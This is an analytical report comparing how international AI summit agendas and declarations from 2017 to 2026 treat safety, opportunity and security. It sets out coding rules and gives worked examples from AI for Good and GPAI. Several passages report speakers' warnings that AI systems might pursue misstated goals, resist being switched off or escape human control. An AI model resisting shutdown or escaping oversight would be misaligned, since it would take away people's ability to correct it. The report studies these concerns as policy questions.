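# Safety, opportunity and security in international AI summit agendas and declarations, 2017 to 2026

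## What is compared, and how agendas and declarations are coded

An AI summit is a meeting at which governments discuss artificial intelligence, usually with companies, researchers and international organisations. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, has run the AI for Good summit in Geneva since 2017. In November 2023 the United Kingdom began a separate series for ministers and heads of government at Bletchley Park. South Korea, France and India hosted the next three meetings, and Switzerland will host another in 2027. Most such meetings end with a declaration, a final text that participants endorse, sometimes called a communiqué or statement. None of the declarations compared here is legally binding, but they show what governments were willing to endorse at the time.

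*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) is mostly about the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the time, and warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), which India's embassy in Belgrade has published in full, does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". The United States, China, the United Kingdom and India endorsed both declarations.

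Anda Bologa of the Center for European Policy Analysis sees governments gradually shifting from wanting to contain AI as a hazard to wanting to win it as an economic asset. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) complicates that account. Nine governments and nine companies signed it less than nine months after the New Delhi summit, and its subjects include cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI systems.

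The host, a co-organiser or a capability event could decide a summit's subject. The host is the state or organisation that convenes the summit, a co-organiser formally shares the running of it, and a capability event is a model release, result or incident that visibly changes what people believe AI can do. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) write in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* that each summit's main focus has largely followed the host country's national priorities. They may well be right, but between one summit and the next the host changed, the models improved and governments elsewhere changed too, so these causes are hard to separate with only a handful of meetings.

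### The meetings

| Meeting | Date | Host | Co-organiser | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI for Good, Geneva | Yearly since 2017 | ITU | Switzerland | Organiser's reports; no regular declaration |
| Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), ministerial meetings | 2022 to 2024 | Japan, India and Serbia in turn | None | Ministerial declarations |
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | None | Declaration; chair's summary |
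| AI Seoul Summit | 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea | United Kingdom | Leaders' declaration; ministerial statement; company commitments |
| Summit on military AI, Seoul | 9–10 September 2024 | South Korea | Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya, United Kingdom | "Blueprint for Action" |
| AI Action Summit, Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | France | India | Joint statement |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | 18–19 February 2026 | India | None | Declaration |
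| AI meeting at the G7 summit, Evian | June 2026 | France | None | G7 statements |
| Meeting on AI and security, Paris | 9 November 2026 | France | None | Declaration, also called the Paris Call |

The New Delhi dates come from the declaration's heading; the whole event ran until 20 February. GPAI, a group of governments, launched in 2020 and joined the OECD, whose members are mostly rich economies, in 2024.

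Several countries appear more than once, which helps because a change of subject under the same host cannot be explained by the host's identity alone. South Korea hosted a civil and a military summit within four months. France hosted in February 2025 and again in November 2026. India chaired GPAI, co-chaired the Paris summit and then held its own.

### Three records and who controls them

A summit leaves a programme, a list of speakers and, usually, a declaration. Different people control each of them.

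Velasco and colleagues describe a summit series without a permanent secretariat, in which each host sets the agenda and decides whom to invite. Outside groups can still contribute sessions. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a university research group, reports in its *AIGI Autumn Newsletter* that it placed three panels on AI safety in the main programme of AI for Good in Geneva. The number of safety sessions there therefore partly reflects that group's efforts.

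Hosts choose the speakers, but only from people who are able and willing to come. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, pointed out at the New Delhi summit that its overlap with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan had kept some people away. Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, add that Nelson's panel was in a distant room in the last session of the last day, and that civil society groups had no place in the main discussions on the day the big technology chief executives attended. A count of speakers gives the distant room and the main stage equal weight, so coders should also record the day and room where the programme includes them.

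The main reason a summit's agenda and declaration can differ is that governments negotiate the declaration, and most speakers have no say in it. The host and its partners fill the agenda with what they want to show, while a declaration can go no further than its least willing signatory will accept. Investment announcements can therefore dominate the agenda while diplomats argue about risk, or the reverse.

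### From host draft to signature

The host's officials usually write a first draft and send it to the other governments. Sherpas, the personal representatives of heads of government, then negotiate the text. The host circulates revised versions until objections stop or time runs out, and governments then decide whether to endorse the final version.

Drafts of summit declarations seldom become public, but one from New Delhi did. On 10 February 2026 the secretariat of the Council of the EU sent the Council's telecommunications working party a "revised" *AI Impact Summit Declaration*, so at least one earlier version had existed. The draft has a blank for the number of countries, and its list of endorsers reads "A", "B", "C". The final text differs from it only in a few corrections of spelling, grammar and punctuation and in the filling or removal of those blanks. Bargaining over substance had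 therefore ended at least nine days before the leaders met, and a speech given at the summit or a model released that week came too late to shape what governments signed.

Countries and organisations can endorse a declaration long after the summit ends, so any count of signatories needs a date. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration almost a year after the summit. For the New Delhi Declaration, India's public broadcaster reported 88 endorsing countries and organisations on 21 February (News On AIR, *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). The embassy's list has 89 names, including the European Union and a UN agricultural fund, and Bologa gives about 91.

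A government that dislikes a draft can try to weaken it or refuse to sign. China did not sign the declaration from the civil summit in Seoul, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation. In February 2025, The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) listed 58 countries as signatories, not including the United States or the United Kingdom. A long list of signatories is weak evidence of strong agreement, because the drafters may only have removed whatever anyone objected to, which is roughly Bologa's view of New Delhi.

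Some final texts do not need agreement among participants. The *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) is a statement by the United Kingdom alone. It is good evidence of what the host wanted to stress but not of what anyone else accepted, so it should be coded separately from the declaration.

### The ladder of verbs

Negotiators who cannot delete a clause can still weaken it by changing its verb. The most detailed guide to such verbs is the *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026), from the Global Governance Program at the University of Toronto, where researchers have checked since 1996 whether G7 members keep their summit promises. The manual sorts verbs into three groups. "Commit", "agree", "pledge" and "will" make a clause a commitment. "Encourage", "promote" and "support" sometimes do, depending on context, while "welcome",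 "note" and "recognize the importance" do not.

"Take note of" should have its own level at the bottom of the scale. The UN General Assembly's *Meaning of the terms "takes note of" and "notes"* (2001), a draft decision from the Assembly's president, describes both phrases as "neutral terms that constitute neither approval nor disapproval". AI summits do not work under UN rules, but diplomats who draft for both probably read the words the same way.

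Here is one invented clause at each rung.

| Verb | Clause | What the signatories have promised |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to, agree to, will | We commit to publish safety test results before a frontier model goes on sale. | To do it |
| Reaffirm, remain committed to | We reaffirm our commitment to publish safety test results before a frontier model goes on sale. | No more than they had promised already |
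| Support, encourage | We encourage developers to publish safety test results before a frontier model goes on sale. | Some backing, while others do the work |
| Recognise, acknowledge, welcome | We recognise the importance of publishing safety test results before a frontier model goes on sale. | Nothing, though they accept that it matters |
| Take note of | We take note of proposals to publish safety test results before a frontier model goes on sale. | Nothing, and they have not approved the idea |

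The Bletchley governments used "resolve" four times, and it fits best at the highest level, next to "are determined to" in the Toronto list. The New Delhi signatories took note of things six times. They used language from the highest level once, in the preamble, where they said they "will work to foster shared understanding" of how AI could serve humanity.

The Toronto work suggests that the verbs in a commitment make some difference to what governments do afterwards. John Kirton and Jessica Rapson coded the verbs of more than 200 commitments by the G20, a group of large economies, and found that the strength of the verb predicted compliance better than anything else they tested. Among the assessed commitments from the 1996 G7 summit, members' compliance averaged 78% for the strongly worded ones and 60% for the weakly worded ones. For the 2025 summit, the manual mistakenly presents the weak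 group's average as 35%, against 78% for the strong group, because Kirton had halved the weak group's score as part of a formula for weighting ambition. Without the halving, it is about 70%, which also fits the overall average of 75%.

A qualifier can also weaken a strong verb. In the Paris declaration of November 2026, the developers "commit" to supporting independent evaluation of their models, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Coders should record such qualifiers with the verb.

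### What counts as safety, opportunity and security

Content analysis means sorting passages of text into categories by written rules, so that documents can be compared and another reader can repeat the work. Assigning a passage to a category is called coding. Three categories matter here:

- Safety covers preventing harm caused by AI systems, whether from accident, misuse or loss of human control.
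- Opportunity covers growth, adoption, investment, development, and access to AI and its benefits.
- Security covers national defence, military use, cyberattack, and the protection of AI systems from attackers.

In a declaration, the unit is the clause, meaning one operative verb and whatever it governs. The Toronto manual has sensible rules for splitting long sentences. "And" normally starts a new commitment unless the two halves are very similar, "or" does not, and the items in a list after "including" do not automatically count as separate commitments. In a programme, the unit is the session, which the coder judges by its title and published description.

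On a speaker list, the unit is the person. The coder classifies each speaker by employer at the time, as government, company, academic, civil society or international body. The employer is a poor guide to the message. At Evian, for example, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman called for an "international forum" to draw up guardrails for AI, according to SecurityWeek's *French President Urges US to Share Cutting-Edge AI*. The coder still counts Altman as a company speaker and records the subject of the talk when coding the session.

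A clause or session may fall into several categories or none. The Paris signatories promised a framework for reducing dangerous misuse of AI in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that clause is coded as both safety and security. "We look forward to meeting again in 2024", from Bletchley, gets no code. Words of general approval such as "ethical" or "human-centric" also get no code unless the clause names a harm or a benefit. Because some clauses and sessions have more than one code, the shares for a document can add up to more than 100%.

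These categories leave a lot out. Human rights, jobs and energy use count only when a clause ties them to a harm from AI systems or to a gain, so a summit devoted to labour law could score close to zero on safety, opportunity and security.

### Three meanings of "security"

"Security" is the hardest word to code in these texts because it has several meanings. Often it means national security. ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* reports that the British government gave the lack of national security content as one reason for not signing in Paris in February 2025. Elsewhere "security" means computer security, either keeping attackers out of AI systems or stopping people from using AI to break into other systems. Sometimes it just means safety.

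Translation contributes to that last use. The French presidency called its November 2026 text *Appel de Paris pour la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) and titled the English version *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The French title uses one noun, "sécurité", where the English uses two, although French can make the distinction and the opening sentence does so with "sûre, sécurisée" for "safe, secure". A coder therefore works from the English text, checks the other language when in doubt, and asks what the clause is supposed to prevent. Clauses about defence or computer security go under security. Clauses about harm that an AI system might do go under safety, whatever noun the drafters chose.

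In the New Delhi text, the governments call "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" a foundation for trust and for "maximizing societal and economic benefits". Opportunity clearly applies because the clause mentions benefits, and security fairly clearly applies because the next sentence is about "security in AI systems". Safety is harder to decide. Engineers call a system robust when it keeps working under strange inputs or deliberate attack, and many would regard that as part of safety, but the clause doesn't mention accidents, misuse or loss of control. Under the rules above, it is therefore coded as opportunity and security but not safety. A reasonable coder could disagree, and the New Delhi text has so few candidates for the safety code that including this clause would raise its safety score above zero.

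*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) applies different categories to 12,924 English-language news articles from North America, China, India and the Middle East. About two thirds of the articles are about AI, and the rest are for comparison. Two language models reduced each article to a moral and then to a few keywords. The researchers grouped 13 of these keywords under "caution", including risk, safety, security, privacy and trust, and ten under "innovation", including growth, opportunity, efficiency and resilience. An article could belong to one group, both or neither.

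That codebook suits their question, which was whether news stories were cautionary or encouraging, but it would suit summits badly. It groups safety with security, so a speech about missile defence and one about runaway AI would be coded the same way. In the New Delhi declaration, the keyword list would count the passage on "secure, trustworthy" AI as caution and the heading "Resilience, Innovation, and Efficiency" three times as innovation.

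Piper and Pearman also found that North American stories about AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral than stories from the other regions. The gap fell to 5.0 points after they allowed for how negative each article was in general, so much of the apparent worry about AI went along with a gloomier style of news. Anyone comparing summit hosts should allow for house style too, because a government that writes about development in every declaration will also do so in its AI declaration.

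### Why two people code the same text

If one person codes everything, readers can't tell whether the results reflect the coding rules or that person's habits. To address this, two people usually code the same passages without seeing each other's answers. In the example below, two imaginary coders decide whether each of ten invented clauses is about safety.

| Clause | Coder A | Coder B |
|---|---|---|
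| We will test models for dangerous abilities before release. | Yes | Yes |
| We will fund shared computing centres for universities. | No | No |
| We will tell each other about serious AI accidents. | Yes | Yes |
| We support secure, trustworthy and robust AI. | Yes | No |
| Our armed forces will keep humans in control of AI weapons. | No | Yes |
| We welcome private investment in data centres. | No | No |
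| Developers will keep the means to shut a model down. | Yes | Yes |
| We will train public officials to use AI. | No | No |
| We will protect AI models from theft. | No | No |
| We look forward to next year's meeting. | No | No |

They agree on eight clauses out of ten, or 0.80. Some of that is luck. Each coder answered yes four times in ten. Had they scattered those answers at random, both would have said yes to 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 of the clauses and no to 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, which makes 0.52 in all. Cohen's kappa, a standard score for agreement, is the agreement beyond luck divided by the most that was possible beyond luck:

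kappa = (0.80 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) = 0.58

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, so 0.58 is middling. The coders disagreed about "robust" and about whether human control of weapons is safety, security or both, so the rules for these two cases need work. Ten clauses are far too few for a stable score, since kappa would rise to 0.78 if Coder A accepted Coder B's coding of "robust". Because a clause can have several codes, each category needs its own kappa.

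Kappa can also be low despite high agreement when a category is rare. Suppose Coder A finds one safety clause in ten and Coder B finds none. They agree on 90% of the clauses, but chance alone would produce the same agreement, so kappa is zero. Because this can happen with a declaration that has almost no safety language, the percentage agreement should appear next to kappa.

Two readers can confirm only what they check. Piper and Pearman had pairs of people rate the keywords for 100 of their articles, and the raters found 96% of one model's keywords and 82% of the other's at least moderately relevant. That is reassuring about the keywords, but it doesn't show whether two people would agree that a given story is cautionary.

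## AI for Good in Geneva, 2017 to 2026

The oldest of these meetings, AI for Good, began as a conference about AI and development. ITU and the XPRIZE Foundation, an American non-profit that runs prize competitions for inventors, held the first summit in Geneva from 7 to 9 June 2017, with some twenty UN agencies as partners. The organisers wanted to use AI to advance the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the 17 goals on poverty, hunger, health, education and other matters that UN members have set for 2030. More than 500 people came, according to ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit Report* (2017).

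Both organisers had reasons to emphasise opportunity. ITU sets technical standards and works to bring telecommunications to poorer countries. XPRIZE expected AI to become a main tool for the teams in its competitions. Its chief executive, Marcus Shingles, told the opening session that billions of newly connected individuals could solve problems that governments and large companies would not.

ITU's report lists about 120 speakers. Only four of them worked for a government, advised one or sat in a parliament, and none was a minister. Google, Microsoft, IBM, Facebook and Audi all sent speakers, so a strong company presence at AI for Good is not new.

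### Coding the 2017 programme

The programme, ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit* (2017), lists twelve plenaries and sixteen "breakthrough groups", which were 90-minute workshops in four tracks. In four of the plenaries, the groups only reported back. Excluding those four, to avoid counting the same subject twice, leaves 24 sessions. The table shows the result of applying the coding rules to each session's title and description.

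| Part | Session | Codes | What decided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plenary | State of play | None | AI's effects on life and organisations |
| Plenary | Transformations on the horizon | None | What to expect from the next AI systems |
| Plenary | Future roadmap | Safety, opportunity | "Safe" development that benefits all |
| Plenary | Privacy, security, ethics and societal challenges | Security | The title alone |
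| Plenary | Common good and sustainable living | Opportunity | AI for the SDGs |
| Plenary | Poverty reduction and capacity building | Opportunity | Ending deprivation, access to AI |
| Plenary | Investments and designing the future | Safety, opportunity | Reducing risks, sharing benefits |
| Plenary | Closing session | Safety, opportunity | Useful applications, "safe" access |
| Privacy and ethics | Enhancing privacy and security | Safety, security | Exposed data, tampering with algorithms |
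| Privacy and ethics | Ethical development of AI | Safety | Life-and-death decisions, liability for harm |
| Privacy and ethics | Future of work | None | Job losses |
| Privacy and ethics | Humans and machines | Safety, opportunity | Help for disadvantaged people, and its risks |
| Common good | AI for prosperity | Opportunity | Productivity and who gains from it |
| Common good | Social good data | Opportunity | Data for the SDGs |
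| Common good | Promoting healthier citizens | Opportunity | AI medicine for poorer countries |
| Common good | Smart cities and communities | Opportunity | Better urban life |
| Capacity building | Ending hunger | Opportunity | Crop yields and food distribution |
| Capacity building | Disaster prevention and relief | Opportunity | Benefits of AI in disasters |
| Capacity building | Education | Opportunity | Teaching fitted to each pupil |
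| Capacity building | Promoting equality in access to AI | Opportunity | Wider access |
| Investment | Investing for impact with AI | Opportunity | Where to put capital |
| Investment | KPI for success | Safety, opportunity | Progress on the SDGs, untested systems in key institutions |
| Investment | Approaches by governments, industries and others | None | Comparing national strategies |
| Investment | Roadmap for collaboration | Opportunity | Sharing AI's benefits |

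Of the 24 sessions, 17 (71%) are coded as opportunity, seven (29%) as safety and two (8%) as security. Four have none of the three codes. Only the group on ethical development is coded as safety alone, and none of the eight groups on the common good and capacity building is coded as safety.

Some of these coding decisions are debatable. The roadmap plenary and the closing session count as safety only because of the word "safe", and a stricter coder would drop both. A more lenient coder would add the groups on work and on equal access, whose descriptions mention job losses and bias. Job losses do not count as safety here because they can happen even when AI works as its makers intended. Safety could therefore apply to between five and nine sessions, and opportunity still applies to clearly more in either case.

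No session was advertised as being about loss of human control over AI, but several speakers raised the subject. A coder who reads only the programme would miss this.

### Long-term risk

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a well-known AI textbook, gave the main warning in the roadmap plenary on the first afternoon. ITU's report summarises his argument that machines will become extremely good at carrying out the purposes people give them, but that people have a long record of stating their purposes badly and so may, like King Midas, get exactly what they asked for and regret it. According to De Geyter (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell also called it "ridiculous" to say that people can simply turn the machines off, and urged the audience to anticipate and avoid "the failure mode".

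Jürgen Schmidhuber, who directs a Swiss AI laboratory, had already told the summit that machines would outgrow humans, and he welcomed the prospect. In the first morning's transcript, ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit* (2017), he reasoned that computing gets ten times cheaper every five years, and so a million times cheaper in thirty. Evolution took about 3.5 billion years to produce a monkey but only some tens of millions more to reach human intelligence, so he concluded that AI at the level of a small monkey would soon lead to human-level AI, and later to an AI civilisation that would spread across the galaxy "in a way where humans cannot follow".

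The comparison with evolution is loose, since engineers need not meet the same difficulties in the same order. It is more striking that Schmidhuber offered so little on control. He said developers would reward robots for doing right and punish them for doing wrong, as parents do with children, and he conceded that nobody could prove the robots would always behave.

Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal thought the field was "very, very far" from human-level AI, and Gary Marcus of New York University largely agreed. Rupert Stadler, then the head of Audi, asked how people could make sure that AI would share their values. In the ethics group, Andy Chen of the IEEE Computer Society, an engineers' association, talked about monitoring AI and deciding on a "kill switch".

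All this took up a small part of the three days. In the final plenary, recorded in ITU's *Closing Session* (2017), Russell talked mostly about how AI researchers should work with UN agencies. Near the end, Russell mentioned having focused on risks on the first day because everyone else was sure to talk about opportunities, and added "I was right". Russell finished with one-to-one teaching as the use of AI that could do the most good.

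ITU's report has eleven pages of examples of useful AI and two on "potential perils". These counts are a rough measure of the balance and overstate the gap, because many pages carry only two short examples. The second page on perils is about why technology alone cannot solve social problems, and the King Midas argument gets one paragraph.

In the session on poverty, the development theme drew in people who worked on other subjects. One speaker was Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which was known for research on threats to human survival. The report quotes Sandberg on software that reads text aloud for people who cannot read. The moderator, Anja Kaspersen of the Red Cross, opened the session by saying that some of the earlier topics might seem a little like science fiction, whereas poverty was "very existent with us today" (ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit* (2017),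 the transcript for 9 June).

### Weapons and crime

Security was more prominent at the summit than its two coded sessions suggest. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, spoke about autonomous weapons in the "State of play" plenary. Nakamitsu said that several states already had naval air defences that could engage targets on their own, and that no technical barrier prevented machines from deciding to take a human life. Such weapons could make it easier to resort to force, weaken the protection of civilians and appeal to people with malicious intentions. No multilateral rules covered military AI, although government experts were to discuss autonomous weapons that November.

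That afternoon, according to ITU's transcript of the session, Salil Shetty, then head of Amnesty International, described two versions of 2037. In the bleak one, robots police the streets and fight wars while automation destroys hundreds of millions of jobs. In the hopeful one, governments have banned fully autonomous weapons. Cindy Smith, director of the UN's crime research institute, warned about criminals and terrorists using AI: "If you build it, criminals will use it."

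Margaret Chan, then the head of the World Health Organization, was cautious for other reasons. In many countries she had visited, most health facilities lacked electricity and running water, so she saw little point in promoting AI to them. She also asked how regulators could license a machine to practise medicine, and whether a patient could sue it for malpractice.

*Summit*, an Intellectual Property Watch news report from the first days, contrasted AI enthusiasts who foresaw "artificial intelligence bliss" with UN representatives who did not yet want to entrust the world to robots. Much of the caution at a UN summit thus came from UN officials. ITU had invited their agencies as partners, and the agencies' mandates cover disarmament, crime and health, so the UN bodies at the summit did not all share a single interest.

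### Proposals instead of a declaration

The 2017 summit produced proposals but no declaration. Each breakthrough group put two or three proposals on a slide, and participants could respond to them in a phone app. In ITU's *"Breakthrough" Proposals on Privacy, Security, Ethics and Societal Challenges* (2017), a transcript of the first proposals session, Shingles insists that this was not voting and compares it to "hitting the like button". The organisers had not expected 90 minutes of discussion to produce guidelines.

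The privacy and security group proposed an international body to coordinate policy, model laws that countries could adopt individually, and public investment in techniques that protect personal data. An audience member called the first two "horrendously general". Reinhard Scholl of ITU replied that the groups had been scrambling to write something down, then stopped taking audience comments because time was short. The group on humans and machines wanted developers to build ethical and legal criteria into AI systems and add "fail safes" to prevent harm. This safety proposal did not bind any government, though it was more concrete than much of what governments later signed.

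Houlin Zhao, then ITU's Secretary-General, said all participants had agreed on the need for a platform where governments, industry and others could discuss AI. His statement, like the British chair's summary from Bletchley Park, is the organiser's own account and does not replace a declaration.

AI for Good's agenda and speakers can therefore be compared with those of the other summits, but a comparison of operative verbs or signatures is not possible. If an AI for Good programme does not mention weapons, the more likely reason is that nobody proposed a session on them or the organisers did not want one, whereas a declaration may omit them because a government struck them out.

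Speakers in Geneva could also be franker than diplomats because their statements were not binding. The US State Department, China's science ministry and Russia's mission to the UN were all listed as participating organisations in 2017. The three seem unlikely to have agreed to sign a text containing Nakamitsu's warnings.

### From 2018 to 2025

The second summit, in May 2018, moved from broad discussion to projects. According to an ITU transcript, a speaker on the last day recalled that the main goal had been to "identify practical applications of AI" that could speed up progress on the SDGs. The other goal was to find ways to ensure "trusted, safe, and inclusive" development. Three of the four tracks covered satellites, health and smart cities. Safety and security came under the fourth, "Trust in AI".

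That arrangement gave safety a regular place but limited its scope. In 2017, plenaries on the future of AI in general had covered what could go wrong. In a track on trust, safety is discussed alongside the projects, as a condition for getting people to use them.

For later years, the comparison covers only 2025 and 2026, leaving out 2019 to 2024. It also relies on speeches, session summaries and reports, which can show that a subject came up but not how much of the programme covered it.

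By July 2025 the summit had more than 11,000 participants, over twenty times as many as in 2017 (Digital Watch's *Closing remarks* (2025)). XPRIZE was no longer the co-organiser. ITU now worked with more than 40 UN agencies, and Switzerland was co-convener, according to Sharing4Good's *AI for Good*. The featured projects still focused on what AI can do for people. In the closing remarks the organisers celebrated a paraplegic Brazilian who had driven a Formula One car using a brain-machine interface, and a system that estimates blood sugar from a person's voice. Robots had featured since 2017, when Hanson Robotics gave a demonstration in a plenary.

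Standards and governance had become separate parts of the summit. ITU's report on AI standards (2025) covers workshops on food systems, transport, skills for the workplace and "multimedia authenticity", meaning ways to tell genuine recordings from fabricated ones. Only the last of these is clearly about misuse. ITU also held an AI Governance Dialogue during the summit.

A session on governance is not necessarily about safety. Digital Watch's *AI Governance Dialogue* (2025) summarises the keynote by Doreen Bogdan-Martin, ITU's Secretary-General. She spoke of a global AI race and of gaps in countries' ability to develop and use AI, and praised AlphaFold, a system that has modelled more than 200 million proteins and helps scientists look for new drugs. Most of these points would be coded as opportunity.

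Security seems to have remained marginal. One participant complained to the Stimson Center (2025) that peace was missing from the main agenda and that supporters had to raise it in side events and workshops. "One session is not enough," the participant said. This is the view of one person who wanted more on the subject, but it fits the pattern of 2017, when individual speakers raised questions of war and peace but few session titles mentioned them.

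### July 2026 and the UN Global Dialogue

In July 2026 the summit shared its week in Geneva with the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. ITU runs AI for Good, while the UN General Assembly created the Dialogue, a separate event, through resolution 79/325. The UN page for the Dialogue's closing plenary, *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, describes the Dialogue as a platform where governments and others discuss international cooperation, share best practices and hold open discussions on AI governance.

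Those purposes do not include negotiating a declaration. It is unclear whether the first Dialogue led to any written outcome. Without an endorsed text, the Dialogue belongs with AI for Good in the comparison, as a source of agendas and speeches.

One group of sessions dealt with AI's social, economic and cultural effects. Its co-chairs were Marc-Alexandre Doumba, Gabon's minister for the digital economy, and a co-founder of Yellow.ai. Pairing a minister with a company founder was a change from 2017, when hardly anyone from a government spoke. According to a United Nations transcript, a speaker at the start of one session asked the organisers to list the environment explicitly on the next year's agenda.

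The UN's new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also presented its first evidence that week. In a speech that ITU published, Bogdan-Martin linked the panel and the Dialogue to AI for Good and described them together as a move "from conversation, to implementation, to impact". She gave risk and benefit equal weight when she told GZERO Media (2026) that both the warnings about AI and its opportunities are real.

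### Does ITU's mandate keep the agenda on opportunity?

The first summit offers some support for the view that a UN agency with a development mandate will talk about opportunity whatever happens in AI. Zhao opened it by describing a Google DeepMind program's victories over the best players of the board game Go. He relayed a remark by the chairman of Nokia that in 2016 the machine had still looked like a human player, but that by 2017 the top players could not win a single match and it "looks like God". The 2016 match had taken place more than a year before the summit, so the organisers had ample time to plan sessions on machines that outperform people, but they built most of the programme around the SDGs.

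However, XPRIZE co-organised the summit that year and wanted much the same emphasis, so ITU's mandate cannot fully explain it. The projects of 2018 and the showpieces of 2025 suggest that the emphasis outlasted XPRIZE's role.

The growth of governance on the agenda is harder to explain by ITU's mandate, because ITU hosted the summit throughout. More capable AI may have caused it, but so may the General Assembly's resolution, Switzerland joining as co-convener, the much larger audience or a change of leadership. Bogdan-Martin, who moderated the closing session in 2017 as ITU's chief of strategy, had become Secretary-General by 2025.

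The evidence supports a modest version of the claim, that ITU keeps development at the centre and makes room for other subjects around it. It does not show that ITU does so "whatever happens in AI", because the comparison has a gap from 2019 to 2024. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and safety could have risen sharply on the programme afterwards and fallen back by 2025. Coding the programmes from just before and just after the release would test this much better, since ITU hosted both.

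## The declarations of the Global Partnership on AI, 2022 to 2024

GPAI's declarations partly fill a gap in the AI for Good comparison, which has no data for the period when ChatGPT came out. GPAI ministers adopted the first declaration in Tokyo on 22 November 2022, eight days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and three more by the end of 2024. India hosted two of the meetings, seven months apart.

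### How GPAI began and how it joined the OECD

Canada and France started work on the partnership in June 2018, according to *The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence officially launched*, an announcement by Mila, a Montreal research institute. They wanted an expert panel on AI like the UN's panel on climate change. The United States stayed out at first. By 2020, according to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024), American officials wanted to shape the new body and build a coalition that would isolate China. They also suggested basing it on the AI principles that the OECD had adopted in 2019.

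Fourteen countries and the European Union launched GPAI on 15 June 2020. In their *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), they announced four expert working groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. They also asked the experts to study how AI could help against COVID-19.

GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022) requires every member to endorse the OECD principles, which an annex copies word for word. GPAI concentrates on applying AI and leaves "high-level AI norms or policy" to others. It also "will not work on issues of national defence", so the absence of military AI from a GPAI declaration is not evidence of the host's priorities. The terms let the incoming chair propose themes for the following year, which gives one government some influence over the agenda.

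By 2024 GPAI had 29 members. Centres in Montreal and Paris ran most of the work, so other members felt little ownership of it. GPAI's budget was also unstable. According to Brookings, many experts thought they had joined to recommend policy, while governments wanted practical tools from them. At the New Delhi summit in July 2024, GPAI merged with the OECD's work on AI. The new partnership kept the GPAI name and brought together 44 countries (OECD, 2024).

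### Coding the four texts

In the table below, the words "safe" and "secure" are coded even in the stock phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy", which gives very little indication of what anyone should prevent. A separate column therefore shows how many clauses count as safety clauses only because they contain that phrase.

| Declaration | Clauses | Safety | Safety by the stock phrase alone | Opportunity | Security |
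|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo, November 2022 | 20 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| New Delhi, December 2023 | 23 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 3 |
| New Delhi, July 2024 | 22 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Belgrade, December 2024 | 22 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

More than half the clauses in every text have no code, mostly because they are about GPAI's own members, money and experts. The opportunity counts depend more on the coder's judgment than the safety counts do. A lenient coder would also count every clause that promotes the "trustworthy" use of AI as opportunity, which would raise Tokyo's count in particular. The security counts come entirely from the words "secure" and "security", since no clause mentions cyberattacks or model theft.

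### Tokyo, before ChatGPT

Japan initiated GPAI's first declaration, according to slides on the summit from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *GPAIサミット2022について* (2022). The ministers used most of the declaration (GPAI, 2022) to welcome new members, revised terms and the experts' work. In their only clause on harm, they opposed "unlawful and irresponsible use" of AI and other technologies that goes against their shared values. They gave no example of such use, and the words "risk", "safe" and "security" do not appear in the declaration.

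In their clearest statement of opportunity, a brief one, the ministers supported Japan's intention to promote a resilient society "through AI deployment and empowerment of citizens". Japan had proposed this theme, and the Tokyo meeting added it to GPAI's existing priorities of climate change, health and human rights.

None of the 21 side events had AI safety in its title. The programme lists Yoshua Bengio, who had spoken at the Geneva summit in 2017, as the organiser of a session on drug discovery.

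The ministers did endorse a fairly detailed safety standard by reaffirming the OECD principles, although the sentence in which they did so does not contain the word "safe". One of those principles is that AI systems should be "robust, secure and safe throughout their entire lifecycle", including under foreseeable misuse. Under the principles, developers should also manage risks to privacy, digital security and safety at every stage.

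Coding a declaration clause by clause misses what it includes only by reference, while coding everything it refers to would give nearly every GPAI text the same high score. It is more sensible to record such references separately. Ministers restated the OECD principles at all four meetings, so that commitment cannot explain why the texts differ.

The OECD had updated its AI principles by May 2024, according to a UK government policy paper published that month. When ministers reaffirmed their commitment to the OECD Recommendation in July 2024, they were endorsing a newer version of the text than earlier declarations had cited under the same name.

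### What entered the text by December 2023

GPAI's next declaration, the *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023), is again based on the OECD principles, democratic values, human rights, and cooperation between governments and outside experts. Its stated purpose is still to guide the responsible use of AI and strengthen GPAI, but much of the rest is new.

Ministers now recognised the "rapid pace of improvement in advanced AI systems", mentioned generative AI, and acknowledged a need to mitigate risks. They listed misinformation, unemployment, lack of transparency and fairness, and threats to intellectual property, personal data, human rights and democratic values. Of these, only misinformation and some of the threats to rights clearly count as safety under the coding rules. In the paragraph that listed unemployment, ministers also praised AI's potential to create jobs. They did not mention accidents,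 weapons or loss of human control.

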